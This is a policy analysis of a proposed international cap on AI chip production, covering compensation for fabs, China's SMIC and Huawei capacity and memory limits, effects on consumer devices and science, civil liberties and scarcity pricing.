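Some American policy already rewards location more than volume. In September 2026 the Commerce Secretary described a planned tariff on chips that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Companies that took CHIPS Act grants also agreed not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China for ten years. A government could make a worldwide quota a condition of its grants in the same way, but the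 quota would bind only companies that took the money.

Governments can all increase their output at the same time now, but under a cap one country could gain only if another lost. If the European Union doubled its share of the market and the United States also gained, the industries in Taiwan and South Korea would have to shrink, and neither country has a reason to help with that. Taiwan accepts TSMC's planned $165 billion expansion in the United States partly because the company is also growing at home.

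A one-for-one rule would also be expensive. The new fab in the example would cost $20 billion and add nothing to world output, while the closed one might have worked for another decade. Companies could reduce the waste by moving machines to the new site or by waiting until an old line was due for replacement. Inspectors would have to confirm that the old line had closed, because keeping both lines in working order under a single quota would shorten breakout time.

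### Paying owners not to produce

The remaining option is to compensate chipmakers for lost output. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid American farmers to grow less cotton, wheat and other crops after prices collapsed in the Depression. The money came from a tax on the mills and other businesses that processed the crops.

The first year showed that paying farmers to grow less can fail to reduce output. They had already planted their cotton, so the government paid them to plough up about 10 million acres, roughly a quarter of the crop. They still harvested about 13 million bales, almost the same as in 1932, because the remaining land yielded unusually well. Good weather helped, and farmers had reason to give up their worst fields. In 1934 Congress added compulsory cotton quotas, with a heavy tax on sales above them. The Supreme Court struck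 down the 1933 Act in 1936, ruling that Congress could not use taxes and contracts to control farming, but Congress soon found other legal grounds for paying farmers.

A chip programme could repeat the cotton mistake if it paid chipmakers to start fewer wafers. TSMC could idle its least productive lines, collect the payment, and get more computing power from the rest through better yields and denser designs. Governments should instead pay for cuts in total computing capacity, measured in TPP, and keep a binding quota alongside the payments.

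The cost of compensating fabs for lost logic wafer orders looks manageable. Halving AI output from the 2026 level would remove orders for about 250,000 wafers a year. At the prices in the example, a fab would lose $27,000 per wafer after materials, so full compensation would be about $6.8 billion a year, or less if the fabs found other work. A levy of about $1,100, or 3% of the price of a $35,000 chip, on each of the 6 million packages still allowed would cover the full amount. AI companies would pay the levy, much as the mills paid for the farm programme. Packaging plants would need more help per wafer because they could not switch to other products.

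Compensation for growth that never happened would cost far more. TSMC alone might forgo $90 billion a year in revenue by 2029 under a freeze, and every company with a plan for a new fab could claim to have lost something. Governments would have to limit payments to capacity that existed, or was well under construction, before negotiations began. Otherwise companies would build fabs to be paid for leaving them idle. Suppliers of machines and chemicals would also have a grievance, because payments to fab owners would do nothing for them. Under the farm programme, many landowners similarly kept the payments and evicted the tenants who had worked the land.

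Paying owners to keep fabs idle would also weaken an agreement meant to prevent breakout, because they would keep the machines and engineers ready to restart. Governments could instead buy the surplus fabs and dismantle them. Two years after opening, the fab in the example would still have $12 billion of its cost to write off, so a buyout would cost at least that much. But governments would pay only once, and a government that later left the agreement would have to rebuild the fab.

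## Could China's own chipmakers defeat a cap?

If China stayed outside a cap, its chipmakers could eventually defeat it, but probably not within the first two years. China made only about 2% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026. If it doubled its output every year while everyone else stayed at the 2026 level, it would catch up in about five and a half years. With other plausible growth rates, it would take between three and eight years. The main constraint on China's growth is high-bandwidth memory. If China joined the cap, it could still cheat, or leave with a working supply chain of its own.

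### How SMIC prints fine patterns without EUV

The Chinese foundry SMIC sold seven-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. It used immersion DUV machines, whose resolution has a physical limit:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The wavelength is 193 nanometres, the best machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, and k, which depends on the process, is hard to push below about 0.28. That gives a half-pitch of 40 nanometres, so the lines repeat every 80. The finest wires in a seven-nanometre chip repeat about every 40. (The "seven" is a trade name and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

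Multi-patterning closes this gap in two ways. In the simpler one, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres. In the other, the fab prints lines 80 nanometres apart, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film in place of each. This doubles the number of lines, and repeating the process doubles it again. The fab then needs more exposures to cut the lines to length.

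In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern seven-nanometre chip. The dozen or so most critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

Each extra step also risks ruining a die. If each of 40 extra steps spoiled 1% of the dies, about a third would be lost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cites a Financial Times report that SMIC raised the yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. SMIC's five-nanometre process is harder still. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. If that premium applies to the whole wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working SMIC die costs nearly six times as much at a 20% yield.

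The Chinese state subsidises these costs, which no ordinary company would accept for long. The method also works at scale, as TSMC and Samsung showed before they switched to EUV.

### China's own lithography machines

China makes its advanced chips with just 343 DUV machines, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026). Most came from ASML, which still services many of them. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (CNAS, 2025) argues that the machines would degrade significantly within a year without that servicing.

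*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of Chinese replacements had begun. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives the target as five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At five a year, China would need almost 70 years to replace its 343 machines.

Huawei is trying to speed this up. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into Chinese fabs. SMIC and Huawei are both testing a DUV machine co-developed by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. The machine's projection lenses come from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If China can't make such lenses itself, the supply of machines could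 stop as soon as someone finds out how it gets the lenses.

China's EUV effort is further behind. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of a December 2025 Reuters report, Chinese engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Asia Times adds that the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, that former ASML engineers helped build it, and that Huawei coordinates the thousands of engineers involved.

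In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026)). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. Its output is 15 watts (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*), compared with the 1,000 watts ASML has demonstrated.

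The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls are futile. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a machine could print its first working chip years before it was reliable enough for a factory. If a cap began in 2027, Chinese chipmakers would probably still be limited to DUV machines for at least its first three years.

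### How many AI chips does China make?

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that a second designer, Cambricon, is also gaining share from Nvidia. Huawei doesn't publish its output, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because many of that year's chips contained dies from Taiwan. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

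In the table, each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, counts as 0.8 H100-equivalents, and each 950, its successor, counts as 0.5. Both figures come from peak 8-bit speeds. McGuire's range for 2026 runs from a median case, which extends the highest public estimates, to a high case with twice as many chips.

| Estimate | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 | Official statement |
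| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | 160,000–240,000 | Dies available, limited by memory |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | 240,000–320,000 | Production targets |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, 2025 | 800,000 | Up to 640,000 | Reported shipments, mostly with TSMC dies |
| Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026 | 800,000 | 640,000 | Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies, two per chip |
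| McGuire, 2026 | 1–2 million | 650,000–1.3 million | Median and high cases |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Not given | Under 800,000 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's output |

The last row assumes that Nvidia makes two-thirds of the world's 30 million H100-equivalents. The three estimates for 2026 agree fairly well, apart from McGuire's high case, which he deliberately set far above what most analysts expect. A figure of 650,000 is a reasonable starting point, but it may overstate the chips' performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100.

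In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training and running models, by three quarters to early 2027. It says each 960 chip is about twice as powerful as its predecessor, the 950 (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is also relying on larger clusters and memory of its own design. McGuire's forecast for 2027 assumed two million 950s, equivalent to a million H100s. If half of them were 960s instead, the total would be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. But Huawei also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

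### Memory is the tighter limit

SMIC could already make far more AI dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for seven-nanometre and finer chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs. A wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies. At a 40% yield, 32 of them work, enough for 16 two-die 910Cs, or about 13 H100-equivalents. A wafer of Blackwell dies from TSMC provides about 60 H100-equivalents.

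If SMIC used all 720,000 of its advanced wafers a year for Ascend dies, they would be enough for about nine million H100-equivalents, roughly 14 times China's estimated output for 2026. SMIC also makes phone processors, but on these assumptions the 2026 output would take only about 7% of its advanced wafers.

Chinese chipmakers are short of HBM. Huawei used to buy it from South Korea, and stockpiled it in 2024 after the press reported American plans to restrict sales, six months before the rules took effect. China's main hope of replacing it is CXMT, the country's leading maker of DRAM, which has to master the stacking process that took even Samsung a long time. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei makes the rest of its chips with stockpiled HBM, smuggled HBM and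 slower kinds of memory. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese production grows through 2030.

### Is China falling behind or catching up?

McGuire argues that export controls are working and that the gap is growing. In his median case, Huawei's computing output falls from just under 3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 1% in 2027. He points out that Huawei planned in its roadmap to make the 950 less powerful than the older 910C, possibly because SMIC struggles to make the 910C in quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

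Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build an industry it might otherwise have neglected. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says they "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and Just Security warns that banning even weakened American chips may encourage independent Chinese manufacturing. Huawei's sales fit this account. The company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). CNAS answers that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency for over a decade and would continue whatever the United States did. It thinks restrictions on tools still slow China down.

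It is hard to know what China would have built without the controls. Both sides can be right about the present, because one describes China's share and the other its growth. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's output triples between 2025 and 2027, and its share falls only because Nvidia's output grows much faster. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2025 level, Huawei's would rise to about 10% of it.

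A production cap would stop Nvidia's growth but not Huawei's. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. If everyone else's production were frozen at the 2026 level, a 46-fold increase would match the whole world's output. His evidence is therefore good reason to think China can't win an open race soon, but much weaker reason to think it couldn't win if only its own production could grow.

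### How long would China need to catch up?

The time depends on three numbers:

years = ln(target ÷ China's output now) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table starts from 650,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The target is 30 million a year if the rest of the world freezes its output, or 15 million if it cuts that output in half.

| China's yearly growth | Basis | Years to match frozen output | Years to match halved output |
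|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Huawei's expected revenue growth | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 2-fold | Twice as many chips, no faster | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.5-fold | The world's growth since 2024 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 4-fold | Twice as many chips, each twice as fast | 2.8 | 2.3 |

How soon China could reach the target depends mostly on how fast its output grows. If output doubles every year, halving the target brings the date forward by one year, as does starting from McGuire's high case of 1.3 million. Starting from the 200,000 that Chinese HBM alone would support delays it by 1.7 years. Raising annual growth from 1.6-fold to fourfold brings it forward by more than five years.

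The last row assumes fourfold growth each year, combining McGuire's assumption that the number of chips doubles with Huawei's claim that the 960 doubles the speed of each. China might manage both for a year. To match the frozen output, it would need 195,000 wafers a month at 910C performance and a 40% yield, more than twice SMIC's planned capacity for 2027. Better yields and designs would reduce that number. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Each 910C carries 128 GB of HBM, so enough of them to equal 30 million H100s would need about twice as much HBM as all the world's AI chips in 2026. Fourfold growth for three years therefore looks very unlikely, and even doubling each year for five years would require CXMT to become one of the world's largest HBM makers.

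Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, also finds that China's domestic production matters most in the long run. It models the gap in installed computing power between the United States and China if the United States strictly enforced its controls. By 2030, the American total would be 17 times China's if Chinese chipmaking expanded slowly, but five times China's if it expanded well. Neither scenario includes a cap on American supply.

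China would begin to weaken a cap long before its output matched everyone else's. If its output doubled every year, China would make 2.6 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 9% of everyone else's frozen output, and 5.2 million in 2029. A two-year freeze would therefore give up little of the American lead, which supports Vagle's (2026) argument in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread its capabilities. A six-year freeze without China would give up much more of that lead.

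Comparing total chip production can also obscure the danger of a single system. The chips China produces in 2026 alone could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 45 days. If a system of that size were dangerous, China could train it despite its small share of world production.

### If China joined the cap

Inspectors would then have to watch SMIC's fabs as closely as TSMC's. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still think monitoring production is feasible. SMIC's yields would be harder to check because they are low and probably still changing. If the true yield were 40% and SMIC declared 35%, it could hide an eighth of its working dies. The rule that fabs keep their failed dies for inspection would matter even more at SMIC.

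China could also build a secret fab without an EUV machine. A single immersion DUV machine could support about 24,000 advanced wafers a year, enough for 300,000 H100-equivalents, if the fab had all the other equipment it needed. Governments would have to account for hundreds of such machines, many of them now in ordinary commercial fabs. The hidden chips would still need about three million HBM stacks, so inspectors would have to watch CXMT's plants too.

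HBM matters just as much if China openly leaves an agreement. SMIC already has spare logic capacity, and closing it would take away China's supply of phone processors. The agreement would therefore have to limit the capacity of China's HBM plants as well as their yearly output.

### Would China want to join?

A quota based on output in 2026 would give China about 2% of the world total. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will reject any deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

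China's best outcome is for everyone else to accept a cap while it keeps building, so an American promise of restraint gives it no reason to sign. A threat to make China worse off outside the agreement could change that. The obvious things to restrict first are American chips, rented computing power, chipmaking tools and the servicing of machines China already has, followed by trade more generally. China still depends heavily on foreign chipmaking tools. According to CNAS, SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

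China has several reasons to defy an American threat to throttle its chip supply. Rhodium Group says the Chinese government already tries to do without American chips in order to build its own industry, and throttling would push it further in that direction. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argues that China has become less vulnerable to American tariffs and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, which Western manufacturers need. The United States also used part of its leverage in November 2026, when it closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. It could still offer to lift such restrictions, but China would have to believe that a later president would not restore them.

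China also has a historical reason for caution. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation with a counterpart in Beijing who, when reminded how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." If China sees arms control as something the losing side signs, it will scrutinize a 2% quota. The two governments are at least talking, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits their May summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

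China would also gain something from a cap. Without one, it could be 17 times behind the United States by 2030 if its own chipmaking disappoints. A freeze would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, whereas export controls on China were never meant to do that. How attractive this looks to China's leaders depends on how well they expect CXMT and SMIC to do, and they know more about that than foreign analysts.

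A rising quota for China would resolve Salib's objection about second place, but other producers would have to make fewer chips. If China's quota doubled every year under a fixed world total of 30 million, it would reach 5.2 million in 2029, and the others would have to give up about a sixth of their output. China would also have to build the factories that would make a later withdrawal dangerous.

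The other members could instead give China a larger share of the chips made in Taiwan, in return for a limit on its own plants. That share could be large. McGuire estimates that three million H200s, delivered in 2026, would have given China more computing power than its own plants could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Because chips wear out, China would lose much of the benefit if it left the agreement. China might well refuse for the same reason, since its government has spent a decade trying to end its dependence on foreign chips.

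## What would happen to consumer, industrial and scientific computing?

A cap on finished AI chips, or on the high-bandwidth memory in them, would probably make phones and computers cheaper, because memory factories would have more capacity for ordinary products. A cap on lithography machines or on all advanced wafers would make phones and computers more expensive. Either kind of cap could reduce scientists' access to computing, but public supercomputers contain so few AI chips that governments could protect their supply by reserving about 1% of output.

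### The memory shortage

The memory shortage that began in late 2025 shows how closely AI and consumer electronics are linked. All three HBM makers gave AI customers priority. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand of nearly 30 years, to improve supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold. A standard laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

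Smartphone shipments have fallen sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) counts 255 million phones shipped in the third quarter. IDC's December forecast, summarised in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), is that shipments will fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, when the average phone will cost $682. Counterpoint Research expects a fall of only 6% in 2027, according to Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). It also reports that phone makers are putting less memory in their phones and dropping cheap models.

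Hale (2026) reported in October, in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, that PC shipments had fallen by 20% in twelve months. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes the decline to AI's demand for memory. In February 2026 the games company Valve said that the memory shortage had made it reconsider the price and launch date of its Steam Machine console. The shortage may affect cars next, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026), which also reports that Samsung's finance chief expects memory to stay scarce through 2028.

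The poorest buyers have lost the most. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese report on the December forecast, says that shipments of cheap phones will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It says Android shipments will fall by 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments by only 2.8%.

Much the same would probably happen if governments limited EUV machines, since AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers as well as memory. Car production would be mostly unaffected by a limit on EUV, because cars rely on older kinds of chip. But if governments also limited DUV machines, to close off the slower route to advanced chips, they would restrict production of almost every kind of chip.

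### How much memory would a cap free?

Halving HBM output would free about 1.1 million memory wafers a year. If each wafer yields three terabytes of ordinary memory, the total would be 3.3 billion gigabytes, enough for about 410 million phones with 8 GB each. IDC expects phone shipments to be 314 million lower in 2027 than in 2025, so the freed wafers could supply memory for all of those phones and for many PCs.

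AI servers also use ordinary memory. In Nvidia's GB200 servers, every two Blackwell packages share a processor with up to 480 GB of the kind of low-power memory used in phones. Making six million fewer packages would free up to another 1.4 billion gigabytes.

A freeze at the 2026 level would free less at first, and the amount would depend on the unit used to set the cap. If governments froze the number of packages, AI companies could take about 50% more HBM by moving from Blackwell to Rubin, which has more memory per package. If governments froze total TPP, each Rubin would use so much of the quota that the industry could make only about 3.4 million a year, which would need less than half of the HBM that AI chips used in 2026.

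Consumers would have to wait for the benefit. 凤凰网 reports that long-term contracts and AI orders already placed take up about half of memory capacity. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC's analysts think PC sales would not recover even if the AI boom cooled, and these commitments may be one reason why. A legal cap would free more of this capacity than a downturn would, because AI companies could not use the HBM they had ordered. Even so, memory makers would need months to change their production lines, and phone makers would need time to bring back the models they had dropped.

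### Gaming cards, cars and robots

The MIRI draft's commentary says that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects", because inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix circuits. Scher and colleagues say this description applies to current chips and expect designs to change.

The claim is sound for monitoring, since a phone maker whose chips look nothing like an H100 would face little extra paperwork. It is much less useful for judging the effects of a cap, because demand for AI chips has multiplied the price of laptop memory even though the two are easy to tell apart. A cap would also give AI companies a reason to buy borderline products, which they now mostly ignore.

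Gaming cards are the clearest example of consumer hardware that a cap might have to count. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but its total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700 is more than 40% of an H100's. Nvidia also sells the same die with three times as much memory in a workstation card. A rule that counted only packages with HBM would miss both, and a million RTX 5090s would add 420,000 H100-equivalents outside the cap. If the cap did count them, gamers and film studios would have to compete with AI companies for the quota.

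IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before GPT-5 appeared, examined whether China could use gaming cards to get round American controls. It found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and train large models about a third as fast. They would therefore do over three times as much training per dollar, before the cost of servers, electricity and engineering. Chinese workshops were already adding memory to gaming cards and rebuilding them to fit in data centres.

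IAPS expected the speed gap to grow to about fivefold by 2035, and thought a stockpile of these cards would fall short of the frontier. But it concluded that nobody had found a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It recommended keeping the American distinction between chips designed or marketed for data centres and all others.

Regulators have since become less willing to rely on what designers say about their chips. The United States presumes that a large advanced chip is meant for data centres. A November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The options now depend partly on where the designer or its parent company is based. That distinction may work for export controls on China, but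 a worldwide cap would have to apply the same test to chips from every country.

Cars and robots will make the boundary harder to draw. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has a TPP of about 4,100, a quarter of an H100's. Ten million cars or robots with one Thor each would contain the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s, almost 9% of the AI chips made in 2026. Tesla plans to use a single chip design in its cars, robots and data centres, so inspectors at the factory could not tell where each chip would end up.

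Governments could exempt chips that are soldered into a vehicle, but they would have to check that nobody removed them. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices face severe political obstacles in sensitive areas such as weapons. It would be simpler to count every such chip at the factory and raise the cap slightly to allow for cars and robots, because inspectors would then never need to open a military vehicle.

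In the Plan A scenario, member countries limit robots separately. They eventually let robot and computing production grow no more than fourfold a year, which is faster than AI chip output grows today. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot still costs about $200,000.

### How many AI chips does science use?

Scientists use the same chips as AI companies, for AI and for conventional simulations. The table lists some of the largest public machines in service by the end of 2025. The last column is a rough conversion from peak 8-bit speeds.

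| Supercomputer | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 45,000 | 44,000 |
| Aurora, United States | 64,000 | 50,000 |
| Frontier, United States | 38,000 | 7,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 5,000 |

Together, the six supercomputers equal about 140,000 H100s, less than two days of the world's AI chip output in 2026. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, while Alps runs Switzerland's weather forecasts as well as university research. But demand is growing. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would be more powerful than all six combined.

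Individual scientific models usually need far less computing power. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of its TPU chips, and a single chip can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The drug company Eli Lilly announced a machine with 1,016 Blackwell chips in 2025. A few models are much larger. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit in the MIRI draft.

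Universities are already short of chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that the cost of computing has marginalised academics and smaller companies. Even researchers at Nvidia can't get all the chips they want. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads one of its research groups, told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes asks for chips and is told they "are sold". A cap without an exemption would make this worse, because university budgets rise much more slowly than those of AI companies.

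### How an exemption could work

Governments could reserve 1% of a cap at the 2026 level for science, which would be 300,000 H100-equivalents a year. Research agencies would allocate the chips, as they already allocate time on supercomputers, and record where each one went. American trade policy offers a precedent for exemptions by use. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes a 25% tariff on chips that exempts those for American data centres.

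Companies and governments would be tempted to abuse the reserve. A company could fund a university laboratory and use its chips, or a government could classify a military project as science. A full year's reserve, gathered in one place, could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 97 days.

A limit for each site would reduce this risk. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings. A science exemption could use the same threshold and require inspections above it. A cluster of that size would take more than a century to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run but only 38 days to complete a 10^24 FLOP run, so governments that wanted to enforce the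 MIRI draft's limit on training would have to set the threshold much lower. Large supercomputers would need inspections at either threshold, which the operators of El Capitan would surely resist.

Makers could also design chips for simulation that are fast at 64-bit arithmetic and slow at the 8-bit arithmetic used for AI. Regulators would have to leave 64-bit speed out of the count, because the TPP formula weights a 64-bit operation eight times as heavily as an 8-bit one.

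Exempting university hardware from the cap would not protect scientists who rely on commercial AI models, which run on the AI companies' own chips. If AI systems do a growing share of research, slower progress in these models could hold back science more than any shortage of university hardware. Governments could not exempt this use without also exempting the AI companies.

### Plan A's rules for phones and laptops

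If AI chips were scarce enough, someone might try to train a large model on ordinary devices. Plan A's designers estimate that this would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Scott Alexander's defence of the plan, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He thinks that only a government could enlist so many devices, and that it could not do so secretly. The largest successful training run spread across different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

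A rough calculation supports the estimate. If the world has seven billion phones and computers, 5–10% is 350 to 700 million. To complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 290 days, each of 500 million devices would have to contribute about 80 billion useful operations per second. A recent phone can do well over a trillion at its peak, so the estimate allows for the huge losses that come from linking slow devices over the internet. Better methods of linking them would reduce the number of devices needed.

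Plan A would leave today's phones and laptops alone. If consumer chip production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, issuing a fixed number of permits that companies could buy and sell. They might also redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI, and allow unlimited production of the redesigned chips. Alexander doesn't expect production to double until the mid-2030s unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. The memory shortage has probably delayed the doubling further.

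The redesign is the weakest part of the proposal. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that could not do this would be useless for games. Designers could make a chip inefficient at the particular operations AI needs, but Nvidia's experience with cryptocurrency is discouraging. In 2021 it deliberately made its RTX 3060 gaming card slow at mining, to keep miners from buying up the supply, and within weeks accidentally released software that removed the restriction.

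### Would chip regulation threaten civil liberties?

Some critics called Plan A's chip rules "Orwellian". Alexander replies that they resemble the American rules for controlled medicines. Factories and large buyers have to register and accept inspections, but most other people notice nothing. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He notes that since January 2026 the US government has required chipmakers to check their customers and send chips to independent laboratories for testing, with little public protest.

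The January rules are a weaker precedent than he suggests, because they set conditions for selling chips to China and do not cover American buyers. The comparison with medicines also partly weakens his case, since he admits that the rules for medicines cause "occasional crippling shortages". His estimate of a few per cent covers registration and inspection, but a cap that left buyers short of chips could raise prices much more.

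Other objections concern later effects. Hobbyists often buy used server hardware, which could require registration. Ordinary computers may one day be as powerful as today's AI chips, and a fixed threshold would cover them. If designers kept making chips just under the limit, regulators would be tempted to lower it until it reached home computers. Software that stops a computer from training AI would have to monitor what the owner does, which is much closer to surveillance than a factory inspection is. Defenders reply that laws often draw arbitrary lines, and that governments can set this one well above anything sold for home use.

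A production cap has an advantage for privacy because inspectors would work in a few dozen factories, and nobody would need to register a home computer unless the cap extended to consumer chips. But if governments also decided who received the scarce chips, they could favour some companies and universities and deny chips to others. They could limit that power by auctioning most of the quota and publishing every exemption.

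## What would scarcity do to prices and smuggling?

Halving the output of AI chips would raise their price by about 40% if buyers were fairly sensitive to price, and double it if they were less sensitive. Either way, the extra that buyers paid per chip would add up to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and who received that money would depend on the rules for handing out permits. Smuggling would probably become more profitable wherever some buyers were shut out, but most smugglers would be moving chips that inspectors had already counted, which would not break a production cap.

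### Scarcity rent

Scarcity rent is the gap between what buyers will pay for the last permitted chip and what that chip costs to make. Its size depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

new price = old price × (old quantity ÷ new quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Suppose the industry sells 12 million Blackwell packages a year at $35,000 each, and a cap allows only 6 million. The price doubles if the elasticity of demand is 1, and rises by a factor of the square root of two, to about $49,500, if it is 2. The table uses a production cost of a quarter of today's price, roughly what Nvidia's profit margins imply.

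| | No cap | Output halved, elasticity 1 | Output halved, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages a year | 12 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Price | $35,000 | $70,000 | $49,500 |
| Cost to make | $8,750 | $8,750 | $8,750 |
| Gap per package | $26,250 | $61,250 | $40,750 |
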